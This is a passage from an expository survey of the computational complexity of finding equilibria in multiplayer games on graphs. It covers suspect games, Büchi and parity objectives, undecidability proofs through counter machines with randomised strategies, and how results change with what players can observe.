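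For reachability objectives, the suspect game becomes a safety game in which Eve must avoid every position where the token is on the target of a losing player who is still a suspect. An algorithm can guess a play made of a path followed by a cycle, determine who loses, solve this safety game in polynomial time, and check that the play stays in positions from which Eve wins.

The problem is NP-hard because the right play can be hard to find, even when deterring deviations is no issue. Bouyer and colleagues show this with a turn-based game built from a logical formula. A variable player moves through the variables and, at each variable x, chooses whether to visit x or "not x". Each clause has its own player, who wins if the play visits one of the clause's literals. Only the variable player has any choices, and an equilibrium in which all clause players win exists exactly when some assignment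 makes the formula true.

With safety objectives, Eve has to meet several goals in the same play. For each losing suspect, she must either force the token onto a vertex that player wants to avoid or clear the player of suspicion. The game's states can record which goals she has met, which multiplies the size of the game by 2ᵖ for p suspects. After a deviation, this factor is again no larger than the transition table, so the check remains polynomial.

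### Why Büchi objectives are easier

With Büchi objectives, visiting more vertices infinitely often can make more players win and never makes a winning player lose. An algorithm therefore doesn't have to try all of the exponentially many sets of vertices that a play might visit infinitely often. It can begin with strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of vertices where a path leads from each vertex to every other. A play that visits every vertex of a component infinitely often makes as many players win as any play that eventually stays in that component, so it leaves Eve with the fewest losers to prevent from winning by deviating.

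The algorithm first removes the targets of all players who have to lose, then repeats these steps:

1. Split the remaining graph into strongly connected components.
2. For each component, find the players who lose if the play keeps visiting all of it, and solve the suspect game for these losers.
3. Delete the vertices and edges of the component that leave Eve's winning positions.

If step 3 deletes nothing, the component is a candidate. The algorithm then checks that the required players win there and that the token can reach the component without leaving Eve's winning positions. On the way, the token may still pass through the targets removed at the start.

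The deletions never remove a smaller solution, because a play that repeats only part of a component has at least as many losers. Eve therefore wins from no more positions than before. Each round either ends the algorithm or shrinks the graph, so the running time is polynomial.

In the game built from a formula, the walker passes each variable only once and has to choose between x and "not x". If the path led back to the start, the walker could visit both infinitely often, and every clause player with a Büchi objective would win. With co-Büchi objectives, extra visits can make a winning player lose, so the walker again faces the difficult choice between x and "not x".

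For parity and Rabin objectives, even checking a guessed play is hard. If Eve loses from a position of the suspect game, a short proof can show it, but nobody knows a general way to write short proofs that she wins. Bouyer and colleagues avoid the need for such proofs by counting the relevant positions from which Eve wins. If there are exactly M, an algorithm can guess which M they are and prove that she loses from all the others, which means that she wins from every guessed position.

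The algorithm sends all its queries to the NP solver in one round. The queries check whether Eve loses from each position and, for every possible value of M, whether a suitable play exists if that value is correct. The algorithm then finds M by counting the positions from which Eve wins, and uses the answer for that value.

### Existence without bounds, and an undecidable case

Turn-based games with these objectives always have a pure equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists is trivial unless it must also satisfy payoff bounds. With simultaneous moves, a pure equilibrium may not exist, as in the matching game.

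Bouyer and colleagues use a matching game to reduce the question of whether some equilibrium meets a payoff bound to the question of whether any equilibrium exists. Before the original game begins, player i and an extra player j each pick 0 or 1. If the numbers match, the token moves to a final vertex where i wins and j loses. If they differ, the original game begins and j wins. In any equilibrium j must win, since otherwise j could switch numbers and win. The original game is therefore played, and i must win it, since otherwise i could switch numbers and win at the final vertex. So the extended game has an equilibrium exactly if the original has one in which i wins. Bouyer and colleagues use reductions of this kind to prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, even without payoff bounds.

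The problem becomes undecidable if objectives can count visits. Suppose a player wins if the play visits two sets S and T equally often, and only finitely often. The difference between the numbers of visits can then act as a counter. In the proof, player B simulates a machine with two such counters and wins if the machine halts. Whenever the machine tests a counter, B must declare whether it is zero. If the declaration is false, the player whose objective corresponds to that counter can leave the simulation and win. There is an equilibrium in which B wins and the other two players lose if and only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

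### Players with several ranked objectives

A player with several goals can rank plays by inclusion, by the number of goals met or by an order of precedence, as in the earlier example with device 1. Under inclusion, one play is better than another only if it meets all the same goals and at least one more, so some plays can't be compared. Bouyer and colleagues also study players who want all their goals met, players who want at least one met, and players who care only about the most important goal a play meets. For the last kind of player, a play that meets only the top goal is as good as one that meets them all.

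Bouyer and colleagues require every deviation from an equilibrium to lead to a play that is at most as good for the deviator, so a deviation to an incomparable play breaks the equilibrium. They note that one could also allow such deviations. Under their stricter definition, if players compare sets of goals by inclusion, a player who deviates from an equilibrium can never meet a goal that the original play did not meet. The strategies therefore remain an equilibrium under any ranking in which meeting more goals is never worse.

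The complexity depends on the ranking and on whether the objectives are Büchi or reachability. In this table, "force" means deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff, and "equilibrium" means the constrained existence problem.

| Ranking | Büchi: force | Büchi: equilibrium | Reachability: force | Reachability: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one goal, or most important goal met | PTIME | PTIME | PTIME | NP |
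| Inclusion | PTIME | PTIME | PSPACE | NP |
| All goals, or order of precedence | PTIME | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Number of goals | coNP | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |

Every entry is a completeness result. For Büchi goals with the ranking "all goals" or an order of precedence, the question without payoff bounds is in NP and PTIME-hard, but its exact complexity is open.

Under inclusion, a deviation breaks the equilibrium if it meets any goal that π misses. The union of the missed targets can therefore be treated as a single Büchi target, and the component algorithm applies. Under counting, the missed targets can't be merged this way, because a deviator may give up some goals and still meet more in total.

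For reachability goals ranked by inclusion, finding an equilibrium is easier than deciding what a player can force, unless NP = PSPACE. To force a set of goals, a player has to visit several targets in one play whatever the opponents do, whereas checking an equilibrium only requires Eve to keep each suspect away from the targets that the suspect misses on π.

### Equilibria with many winners

In *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, Bhaduri (2025) keeps the model with simultaneous moves and asks whether some equilibrium has at least v winners. The algorithms that guess a play can count its winners. The problem is NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, solvable in polynomial time for Büchi, and PSPACE-complete for Muller. For parity, it is NP-hard and solvable in polynomial time with one batch of queries to an NP oracle.

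Bhaduri also asks whether a game has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning one where no other play, equilibrium or not, has all the same winners and at least one more. On the channel with Büchi objectives, the rotation is Pareto-optimal, while "device 1 sends forever" is not. For Büchi objectives, this question can also be answered in polynomial time, because the component algorithm returns the largest components that an equilibrium play can repeat, and it is enough to compare their winners with those of the game's other reachable components.

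For reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, Bhaduri states that the Pareto question is NP-hard and solvable in polynomial time with repeated queries to an NP solver, but the proofs of both bounds have gaps. The algorithm compares numbers of winners, but an equilibrium in which only device 1 wins can be Pareto-optimal even if devices 2 and 3 both win on some other play. The hardness proof uses games in which one player makes every choice and always wins. Every play of such a game is an equilibrium outcome, so a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists whether or not the encoded formula is satisfiable. A weaker upper bound of Σ₂ᴾ is easy to prove by guessing an equilibrium and using an NP solver to check whether any play improves on its set of winners.

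### Deviations by groups

A Nash equilibrium does not guard against two players deviating together, which can easily happen on a network where one person controls a laptop and a phone. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) studies this problem for games with limit-average payoffs and simultaneous moves, in which players see past actions. Strategies are k-resilient if no group of k players can raise any member's payoff by deviating together. They are (t, r)-immune if no group of t players can lower anyone else's payoff by more than r. A robust equilibrium has both properties.

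Suppose the three devices on the channel take turns sending, and if any device breaks the rotation, the others send in every slot from then on. These strategies are 2-resilient, because the one remaining device can block the other two. They are not 3-resilient, because all three devices could agree to let device 1 send alone, which would raise device 1's limit average from 1/3 to 1.

One faulty device that always sends lowers the others' payoffs from 1/3 to 0, so the rotation is (1, r)-immune only for r ≥ 1/3. Because any device can jam the channel, strategies can fully protect against one fault, that is, be (1, 0)-immune, only if every device already earns 0, as when all three always send.

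Brenguier's algorithm uses a relative of the suspect game. Eve proposes an action tuple, Adam answers with a tuple of his own, and the game records the set D of players whose actions have differed from Eve's proposals. For k-resilience, Eve's task depends on the size of D at the end:

- If D has more than k members, Eve wins automatically.
- If D has exactly k members, none of them may gain.
- If D has fewer than k members, no player at all may gain, because anyone could have joined the group without making it too large.

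This game can have exponentially many positions, but D never shrinks, so it changes at most once per player. An algorithm can analyse the positions with one set D at a time and recurse on the larger sets that Adam can reach from there. This algorithm needs only polynomial memory, and Brenguier proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

Brice studies a related notion for turn-based games, the strong secure equilibrium, in which no group can harm another player without also harming one of its own members. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists within given payoff bounds is PSPACE-complete for parity objectives.

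### Credible threats in turn-based games

The suspect game allows punishments that hurt the players who carry them out. Subgame-perfect equilibria exclude threats that the players would not want to carry out. Brice's algorithms for finding these equilibria are for turn-based games. They give each vertex a demand, which is the payoff that the player who moves there will insist on, and a step called negotiation raises the demands until they are consistent with each other.

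The earlier game with vertices a and b illustrates the method. Ending it pays both players 1 at a and 2 at b, and an endless play pays them 0 and 3. The negotiation goes as follows:

1. By ending the game, player 1 can guarantee 1 at a and player 2 can guarantee 2 at b. These are the first demands.
2. If player 1 moves the token to b, the only continuation that meets both demands is that player 2 eventually ends the game there. Player 1 can therefore expect 2 and raises the demand at a to 2.
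3. Player 1 will now never accept the payoff of 1 for ending the game at a. Player 2 can keep sending the token back and get 3, so the demand at b rises to 3.
4. No play gives player 1 at least 2 and player 2 at least 3, which confirms that the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

If the final demands can be met, the plays that meet them are exactly the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria. In limit-average games, an algorithm cannot just repeat the negotiation step until the demands stop changing, because they may never stop. Brice nevertheless proves that finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium within payoff bounds is NP-complete for co-Büchi, parity and limit-average games.

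Some other payoffs cause difficulties even for ordinary Nash equilibria. In energy games, where a player loses if a running total of weights falls below zero, Brice proves that the constrained existence problem is undecidable. For discounted sums, the constrained existence problem is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem, which is to decide whether some infinite sequence whose terms are each one of two given numbers has a discounted sum equal to a given target. Nobody knows whether that problem is decidable.

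## Undecidability when players may randomise

If players may randomise and use memory, no algorithm can decide for every game whether it has an equilibrium within given payoff bounds. Ummels and Wojtczak proved this for limit-average games and classified the problem by the strategies the players may use:

| Strategies | Complexity | Games for which the problem is already this hard |
|---|---|---|
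| Pure and stationary | NP-complete | three players, rewards 0 and 1 |
| Pure | NP-complete | rewards 0 and 1 |
| Randomised and stationary | in PSPACE; hard for NP and for the square-root sum problem | rewards 0 and 1 for NP; eight players with terminal rewards for square-root sum |
| Randomised | undecidable | 14 players with terminal rewards |

All the games in the last column are turn-based and deterministic.

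The proof for the first row uses a game on a graph with n vertices in which only player 0 moves the token. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 at the starting vertex, and player 2 gets a reward of 1 at every other vertex. A positional strategy makes the token repeat a single cycle. Player 1 can get a limit average of 1/n and player 2 a limit average of (n − 1)/n only if this cycle visits every vertex once. Deciding whether a graph has such a cycle is NP-complete.

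For pure strategies with memory, an algorithm can guess how the others would punish each player, then use linear programming to look for a suitable play. With terminal rewards, the problem for pure strategies can be solved in polynomial time, because pure strategies in a deterministic game yield either the reward at some terminal vertex or zero. Allowing randomisation in these games makes the problem undecidable.

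### Threats that force exact probabilities

A small game, adapted from Ummels and Wojtczak, shows what randomisation adds. Player 1 may quit first, and then player 2 may quit. A player who quits gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. If neither quits, player 0 chooses between two endings. Player 0 gets 1 in both, but one ending gives 2 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, and the other gives 0 to player 1 and 2 to player 2.

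If player 0 tosses a fair coin, players 1 and 2 each expect 1 and have no reason to quit. If player 0 favours one ending, the player who expects less than 1 quits. So player 0 can get 1 in an equilibrium only by choosing each ending with probability exactly 1/2. With pure strategies, player 0 gets 0 in every equilibrium.

Other rewards can enforce other probabilities. If the endings pay 1 and 0 instead of 2 and 0, and quitting pays q to player 1 and 1 − q to player 2, then player 0 must choose player 1's favourite ending with probability q.

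Another example shows why memory matters. Players 1 and 2 can each divert the token to a vertex d, where player 0 gets nothing and must give a reward of 1 to one of them. If neither diverts it, player 0 gets 1 and they get nothing. Player 0 can deter both by always rewarding the player who did not divert the token. A stationary strategy cannot do this, because it depends only on the current vertex, which is d in both cases. Whatever probabilities player 0 uses there, player 1 or player 2 has a chance of the reward and so gains by diverting the token.

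### Simulating a counter machine

The undecidability proof, like the earlier one about objectives that count visits, uses two-counter machines, whose halting problem is undecidable. Such a machine can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether the counter is zero. Ummels and Wojtczak translate each machine into a turn-based game with terminal rewards. The game has an equilibrium in which player 0 gets at least 0 if and only if the machine runs forever.

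Each step of the machine corresponds to one round of the game. At the start of a round, several players may quit, which gives player 0 a payoff of −1. If nobody quits, the game continues to the next round with probability 1/2, or goes to a final choice for counter 1 or for counter 2 with probability 1/4 each. Player 0 makes these random choices, and four players enforce the probabilities by threatening to quit.

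The final choice stores the value of the counter. If the counter holds i, Player 0 picks the first of two options with probability 2⁻ⁱ, so the values 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

Two players, A and B, check that player 0 updates the counter correctly from one round to the next. If the game ends in this counter's final choice, they share a total reward of 4. Suppose the machine adds one to the counter. A's rewards are then as follows, and B gets the rest:

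| Game ends in | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| this round | 2 | 3 |
| next round | 4 | 0 |

Let c be the probability of the first option in this round and c′ the probability in the next. These two rounds contribute

¼ · (2c + 3(1 − c)) + ⅛ · 4c′ = ¾ − c/4 + c′/2

to A's expected payoff. With probability 1/4, the game continues beyond both rounds, and A and B are in the same situation again.

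The game ends in this counter's final choice with probability 1/2, so the total expected payoff of A and B is 2. Since either can quit for a payoff of 1, each must expect exactly 1 in an equilibrium where nobody quits, both now and two rounds later. The later rounds contribute 1/4 to A's payoff, so these two rounds must contribute 3/4. This requires c′ = c/2, which adds exactly one to the counter.

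For example, suppose the counter holds 2 and should rise to 3. If the later rounds are correct, the expected payoffs are:

| c′ | New counter value | A | B | Who gains by quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | nobody |
| 1/4 | 2 | 1.0625 | 0.9375 | B |
| 1/16 | 4 | 0.96875 | 1.03125 | A |

Replacing the reward of 4 with 2 forces c′ = c, which leaves the counter unchanged. Replacing the 4 with 1 forces c′ = 2c, which subtracts one from the counter.

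When the machine tests a counter, player 1 declares whether it is zero, and if the declaration is false, some player gains by quitting. If player 1 declares a zero counter to be positive, the next instruction subtracts one, so c′ would have to be 2, which is impossible for a probability. If player 1 declares a positive counter to be zero, the game fixes c′ at 1, but A and B require c′ = c, which is less than 1.

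Each counter has two such pairs of players, which take turns so that every two consecutive rounds are compared. With these eight players, the four who enforce the other probabilities, and players 0 and 1, the game has 14 players.

If the machine never halts, the players can simulate it correctly, and with probability 1 the game ends in a final choice that gives player 0 a payoff of 0. If the machine halts, a correct simulation eventually gives player 0 a negative reward with positive probability, and if the players simulate it incorrectly, one of them quits. Player 0 therefore cannot get 0 in an equilibrium.

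The simulation needs randomisation because player 0 could not otherwise represent a positive counter value. It also needs memory, because the machine may return to an instruction with different counter values, and without memory player 0 would have to use the same probability at every visit to a vertex. A fixed number k of memory states would not be enough, because the counters can grow without limit. Ummels and Wojtczak show that the problem is in PSPACE for randomised strategies with k memory states, and in NP for pure ones.

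Random transitions can provide the probabilities instead. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2009) shows that the problem is undecidable for turn-based games with random transitions, even for pure strategies. A player can produce the probability 2⁻ⁱ by making the outcome depend on i fair coin flips. The case of randomised strategies was still open at the time.

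### What the theorem rules out

Turn-based limit-average games always have an equilibrium, so for them the theorem concerns only equilibria within payoff bounds. With simultaneous moves, Ummels and Wojtczak prove that even the existence of any equilibrium is undecidable. They let player 0 choose at the start between the counter-machine game and a game that has no Nash equilibrium and in which player 0's payoff is always 0. If the counter-machine game has an equilibrium that gives player 0 at least 0, so does the combined game. Otherwise, player 0 would always do better by choosing the second game, so the combined game has no equilibrium.

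Some games can still be solved even though the problem is undecidable in general, such as those built from machines known to halt. But a machine can also search for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers, and deciding whether the game built from that machine has the required equilibrium would settle the conjecture.

The theorem also rules out a weaker program that eventually confirms every game with a suitable equilibrium but may run forever on the others, because such a program could confirm that a machine never halts. Such a program does exist for equilibria in finite-memory strategies, because it can search for equilibria with one memory state, then two, and so on.

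Restricted questions can still be easy. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a turn-based game with random transitions has an equilibrium in which every player either wins or loses with probability 1. This result covers parity objectives with a bounded number of priorities.

### From 14 players to three

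Bouyer, Markey and Stan (2014), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games*, reduced the number of players to three for games with simultaneous moves, in which strategies depend only on the vertices visited and not on the actions. Hansen and Sølvsten (2020), in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, list the earlier bounds for turn-based games, including a result by Das and colleagues for five players. All the results in the table concern terminal rewards:

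| Players | Moves | Transitions | Rewards | Undecidable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | turn-based | deterministic | positive and negative | equilibrium within payoff bounds |
| 10, later 5 | turn-based | random | not negative | equilibrium within payoff bounds |
| 3 | simultaneous | deterministic | 0 or 1 | equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1 |
| 3 | simultaneous | deterministic | −1, 0 or 1 | any equilibrium |

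The three-player proof stores the counters in payoffs. A single number x = 2⁻ᵃ · 3⁻ᵇ represents both counter values, a and b. Players 1 and 2 get 4 + x and 4 − x, and player 0 must get the maximum payoff of 1. One part of the game multiplies x by a fixed factor such as 2 or 3, and another compares x with a payoff from a game whose possible values are known. To test whether a is zero, for example, the game only needs to check whether x is a power of 1/3.

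Players 1 and 2 can stop the game at many points and leave player 0 with nothing. Their payoffs always add up to 8, so player 0 cannot give one of them more without giving the other less. They therefore check each other as A and B do in the 14-player proof, and one such pair is enough for both counters. Finally, the proof replaces each ending that pays y and 8 − y with a simultaneous choice. In its only equilibrium, both players randomise uniformly, so player 1 gets all 8 units with probability y/8.

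Simultaneous moves make this problem harder. For deterministic turn-based games with rewards 0 and 1, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether player 0 wins with probability 1 in some equilibrium.

Bouyer and colleagues also show that, with three players, it is undecidable whether an equilibrium exists in which the players' payoffs add up to at least a given amount. It is also undecidable whether an equilibrium in finite-memory strategies of any size satisfies a payoff constraint. If the three players have safety objectives, an equilibrium always exists, but it is undecidable whether there is one in which player 0 gets 0.

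The result in the last row of the table needs negative rewards because its proof uses the snowball game, which has no equilibrium. Bouyer and colleagues point out that, contrary to claims in earlier papers, adding 1 to all the terminal rewards of that game does not preserve the lack of an equilibrium, because an endless play still has payoff 0. In the original game, the thrower prefers an endless play to wasting the snowball, which has payoff −1. After the change, both have payoff 0, so there is an equilibrium in which the runner always hides and the thrower throws at once. In 2014 it was still open whether every two-player game with simultaneous moves and non-negative terminal rewards has an equilibrium, and whether the problem with payoff constraints is decidable for two players.

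### Stationary strategies

Restricting players to stationary strategies makes the problem decidable, because a finite list of numbers then describes all their behaviour. As in the exact comparison of values, an algorithm can write the conditions as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities and solve it in PSPACE. The conditions here are that no player gains by deviating and that the payoffs are within the bounds.

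Ummels and Wojtczak show that exact answers can still be difficult to compute. For a given fraction p, they build a game in which player 1's highest payoff in a suitable stationary equilibrium is √p. Combining several such games gives a sum of square roots, which an algorithm would have to compare with the payoff bound.

Hansen and Sølvsten proved that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete, and so exactly as hard as solving such systems in general. This holds even for deterministic turn-based games with 13 players, non-negative terminal rewards and no cycles. In these games, you can easily find some equilibrium by working backwards from the end, but finding one that meets the payoff bounds is hard.

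In the proof, player 1's probabilities at certain vertices represent the unknowns of a polynomial system. Several paths lead to each of these vertices, and a stationary strategy must use the same probability there whichever path the token took. Two choices in a row, with probabilities x and y, both occur with probability xy. To enforce an equation q(x) = 0, the game gives two players the payoffs r + s·q(x) and r − s·q(x), where r and s are positive constants, and lets either of them quit for r. If q(x) ≠ 0, one of them gains by quitting. When the graph may contain cycles, even deciding whether a deterministic turn-based game has any stationary equilibrium is ∃ℝ-complete.

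Restricting players to stationary strategies also restores decidability for the robust equilibria described earlier, which protect against groups of deviators. Brenguier gives an algorithm that uses exponential memory.

### Tolerating small gains

Even with stationary strategies, exact equilibria may require tiny probabilities. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini, 2025) gives a five-player game with n parts, each of which forces player 0 to use the square of the previous part's probability. The last probability is 2 to the power −2ⁿ, which for n = 7 is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

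Asadi and colleagues therefore consider stationary ε-equilibria. Their results cover turn-based games, with or without random transitions, but not games with simultaneous moves. An algorithm for their problem must answer "yes" if an exact stationary equilibrium meets the payoff bounds, and "no" if no stationary ε-equilibrium meets them to within ε. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

Their algorithm guesses strategies whose probabilities are floating-point numbers, then uses an NP oracle to check that no player can gain too much by deviating. The problem is therefore in NP with an NP oracle, and it is also NP-hard. In the five-player game, a stationary ε-equilibrium whose probabilities need only polynomially many digits can give player 0 the required payoff. Asadi and colleagues conjecture that such short probabilities are always enough, which would put the problem in NP.

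Ummels and Wojtczak's undecidability proof for strategies with memory, which simulates a counter machine, no longer works if players ignore small gains. The game in the proof reaches its thirteenth round with probability 2⁻¹², or about 1 in 4,000. The checking players' rewards are at most 4, so errors from that round on change their expected payoffs by less than 0.001. Players who ignore gains below 0.001 would not enforce a correct simulation from then on. The problem may still be undecidable when players ignore such gains, but showing this would require a different proof.

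### Imprecise deviations and extreme attitudes to risk

*Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) relaxes the definition in another way, by assuming that players who deviate cannot carry out their new strategy exactly. Equilibria then always exist, even in stationary strategies, and an algorithm can find one in PSPACE.

The snowball game shows why. Suppose the runner always hides and the thrower throws at once, which gives the runner 1 and the thrower −1. Normally the thrower could do better by waiting forever. But if the thrower might throw by mistake in each round with some fixed positive probability, a throw eventually happens with probability 1, so the thrower still gets −1 and gains nothing by deviating.

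Brice keeps deviations exact but changes how players value uncertain payoffs. A pessimist considers only the worst payoff that has positive probability, and an optimist only the best. Neither cares whether that probability is 1/4 or 1/8, so such players would not enforce the probabilities that store the counters. For turn-based games with random transitions and terminal rewards, deciding whether an equilibrium exists within payoff bounds is NP-complete if every player is either a pessimist or an optimist, but takes polynomial time if all are optimists.

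With non-negative rewards, Brice's algorithm finds a stationary equilibrium for such players by starting with strategies that use every available move and removing moves step by step. In one example, two pessimists take turns and either can end the game, which gives a reward of 1 to the player who ends it and 2 to the other. If both randomise, each expects to be the one who ends it and so expects a reward of only 1. One of them can do better by never ending the game, because the other eventually will. The algorithm therefore removes that player's option to end it. The result is an equilibrium because the other player would get nothing if they also never ended the game.

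## How the results change with what players observe

Players see past action tuples in the games of Ummels and Wojtczak, but only past vertices in those of Bouyer and colleagues. A small three-player game shows that this difference can matter.

### The defection game

Players 1 and 2 each stay or defect. If both stay, the game ends with payoffs (1, 1, 0). Otherwise the token moves to a vertex d, where player 3 chooses between two endings:

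| Player 3's choice at d | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Player 3 gets 0 in any case, so has no reason to avoid carrying out a threat. If player 3 sees the actions, they can threaten to choose right if player 1 defects and left if player 2 does. A lone defector then gets 0 instead of 1, so staying is an equilibrium.

If player 3 sees only that the token is at d, a pure strategy makes player 3 choose the same ending in both cases. Player 1 gains by defecting if player 3 chooses left, and player 2 does if player 3 chooses right, so no pure equilibrium has payoff (1, 1, 0). The game still has other pure equilibria. In one of them, player 1 defects, player 3 chooses left, and player 2 gets nothing.

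Player 3 can restore the equilibrium by tossing a fair coin. If player 3 chooses left with probability p, player 1 expects 2p from defecting and player 2 expects 2(1 − p), so only p = 1/2 deters both. But if the endings paid 3 instead of 2, a defector would expect 1.5 when player 3 tosses the coin, and player 3 could not deter both players without seeing the actions.

### Reasons for each definition

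Bouyer and colleagues argue that strategies based on vertices are more realistic for distributed systems, where a component may notice only the effects of others' actions. Almagor and Guendelman (2022), in *Concurrent Games with Multiple Topologies*, call the use of such strategies a standard and natural assumption for concurrent models.

The model in which players observe only the vertices is more general than the one in which they also observe actions, because vertices can record the last action tuple. In the three-device channel game, recording it increases the number of vertices from five to eight, one per tuple, and the size of the transition table from 40 entries to 64. With n vertices, k players and m actions per player, the new table has at most n·m²ᵏ entries, which is no more than the square of the old table's size. In the defection game, the same construction splits d into three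 vertices, for a defection by player 1, by player 2 or by both.

Game theorists usually assume that players see past actions, and many existence proofs use this to detect deviations. Visible actions also make equilibria easier to find, because the other players immediately know who deviated and can unite against that player. Bouyer and colleagues note that, for parity objectives, the complexity of finding an equilibrium within given payoff bounds drops to NP when actions are visible.

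Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance*, give another reason to be wary of strategies based on vertices. Verification tools often shrink a game by merging bisimilar vertices. Two vertices are bisimilar if they have the same labels and every action tuple leads from them to vertices that are again bisimilar. Merging preserves which temporal properties hold, but it can change the equilibria. The three copies of d are bisimilar, and merging them removes the pure equilibrium in which both players stay.

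Gutierrez and colleagues show that merging vertices can even remove every pure equilibrium. In their example, players 1 and 2 each want a certain label to appear at some point, and player 3 wants to prevent both. An equilibrium exists if player 3's vertex reveals who deviated, but none exists once a tool has merged the two possible vertices. Bisimilar games have the same equilibria if strategies depend on past actions, or only on the labels of past vertices. For strategies that depend on the vertices themselves, Gutierrez and colleagues could prove this only for special classes of games, such as certain two-player games.

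### Public signals

Some games fall between these definitions, with players learning something about the actions but not everything. In *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (Bouyer, 2017), all players receive the same signal after each step, which depends on the action tuple and the next vertex. This is the model with hidden actions if the signal is only the next vertex, and players see everything if it also includes the action tuple.

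A signal that shows only whether player 1 defected is enough for the defection game. If player 1 stayed but the token is at d, player 2 must have defected. A signal that shows only the number of defectors is useless to player 3, since a single defector could be either player.

Players also remember their own actions, so they may know more than the public signal reveals. Suppose players 1 and 2 can each cancel the other's reward at d. If one defects, the one who stayed knows it and can cancel the defector's reward, even though player 3 still cannot tell which of them defected. Bouyer uses the same effect in a three-player example where deviations by players 1 and 3 produce the same signal. Player 2 must respond to both deviations in the same way, but the innocent suspect knows who deviated and can adapt the punishment.

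To find equilibria, Bouyer extends the suspect game between Eve and Adam. Each position lists the vertex where the token is if nobody has deviated and, for each player, the vertices where it could be if that player has deviated. Eve proposes an action tuple for each of these cases. If a player cannot distinguish two cases, Eve must propose the same action for that player in both. Adam then picks the next signal. Eve can win for given payoffs if and only if the original game has a pure equilibrium with those payoffs.

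This game can have exponentially many positions, and the algorithms need the signal to determine every player's payoff. The table compares the complexity of finding a pure equilibrium within payoff bounds:

| What players learn | Payoffs | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| vertices and actions | parity | in NP |
| vertices | parity | complete for polynomial time with one batch of NP queries |
| a public signal that determines all payoffs | parity | in exponential space, EXPTIME-hard |
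| a public signal and their own actions, which together determine their own payoff | limit average | undecidable, even with two players |
| private signals | win-or-lose objectives | undecidable with three players |

The result for limit averages comes from games in which one player is blind. A blind player must commit to a fixed infinite sequence of actions, and no algorithm can decide whether some sequence guarantees a positive average against every opponent. Bouyer turns this into a question about equilibria by letting player 1 always earn 0 and player 2 earn the negative of the blind player's reward. Player 1 can then act as the blind player and has no reason to deviate, so the two players' strategies form an equilibrium exactly when player 2 has no better reply to player 1's sequence.

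### Messages along a communication graph

Players who cannot see a deviation may hear about it from others. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (Bouyer and Thomasset, 2019) assumes that everyone sees the vertices and that a second graph connects the players. An arrow from player a to player b means that b sees a's actions and receives a's messages. Actions are hidden if this graph has no arrows and visible if it has all possible arrows.

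In the defection game, an arrow from player 1 to player 3 is enough for the threat to work. If player 3 relies on a witness instead, the message may arrive too late. Suppose player 4 sees player 1's action and can send messages to player 3. Player 4 sends the accusation together with its next action, just as player 3 has to choose an ending. The threat then works only if the game has at least one more round before that choice.

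Bouyer and Thomasset illustrate the role of the graph with five players, numbered 0 to 4. Players 2, 3 and 4 each get 1 if the token keeps alternating between two vertices. Any one of them can keep diverting it, which would give all three a payoff of 2. Players 0 and 1 always get 0, but together they can move the token to one of three final vertices. Each of these vertices gives 0 to one of players 2, 3 and 4 and 2 to the other two, so players 0 and 1 both need to know whom to punish.

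In one communication graph, player 0 observes player 4, who observes player 3, and player 1 hears from player 0. A deviation by player 3 or 4 leads to an accusation that reaches players 0 and 1 within a few rounds. If no accusation arrives, they conclude that player 2 is responsible. The alternating play is therefore an equilibrium outcome. The same is true if player 0 observes players 3 and 4 directly. But if player 0 observes only player 4 and hears nothing about the others, players 0 and 1 can never distinguish player 2 from player 3, and the play is no longer an equilibrium outcome.

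Players may send arbitrary messages in this model, but Bouyer and Thomasset prove that equilibria using a very simple protocol achieve every payoff that pure equilibria can. Nobody sends anything while the token follows the agreed play. When it leaves that play, those who saw the deviator's action send the deviator's name, and everyone who receives the name passes it on. Players can ignore a deviation that leaves the vertices unchanged, because payoffs depend only on vertices. The deviator cannot mislead anyone with a false accusation, because whoever receives it also saw the deviator's action.

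In earlier work on games that repeat a single round forever, players spell out the deviator's name through their actions. According to Bouyer and Thomasset, this works if and only if the communication graph is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves the others connected. On a general game graph, the token may reach a vertex from which punishment is no longer possible before the players finish spelling out the name.

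### Hidden vertices

So far, players have mostly been uncertain about who acted. If they do not know where the token is, even the two-sided questions of ATL become much harder. In the version of ATL with partial information, each player sees some of the vertex labels, and a player's strategy may depend only on what that player has seen. Formulas are also restricted by what players can see. For example, one can ask whether player a can bring about p only if a can see p.

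Yannakakis proved that no algorithm can decide such questions for coalitions of several players, even in turn-based games. A player acting alone can track the situations that fit the observations so far. Two cooperating players must each also consider what their partner may have seen, what their partner thinks they have seen, and so on, and in general no finite record is enough.

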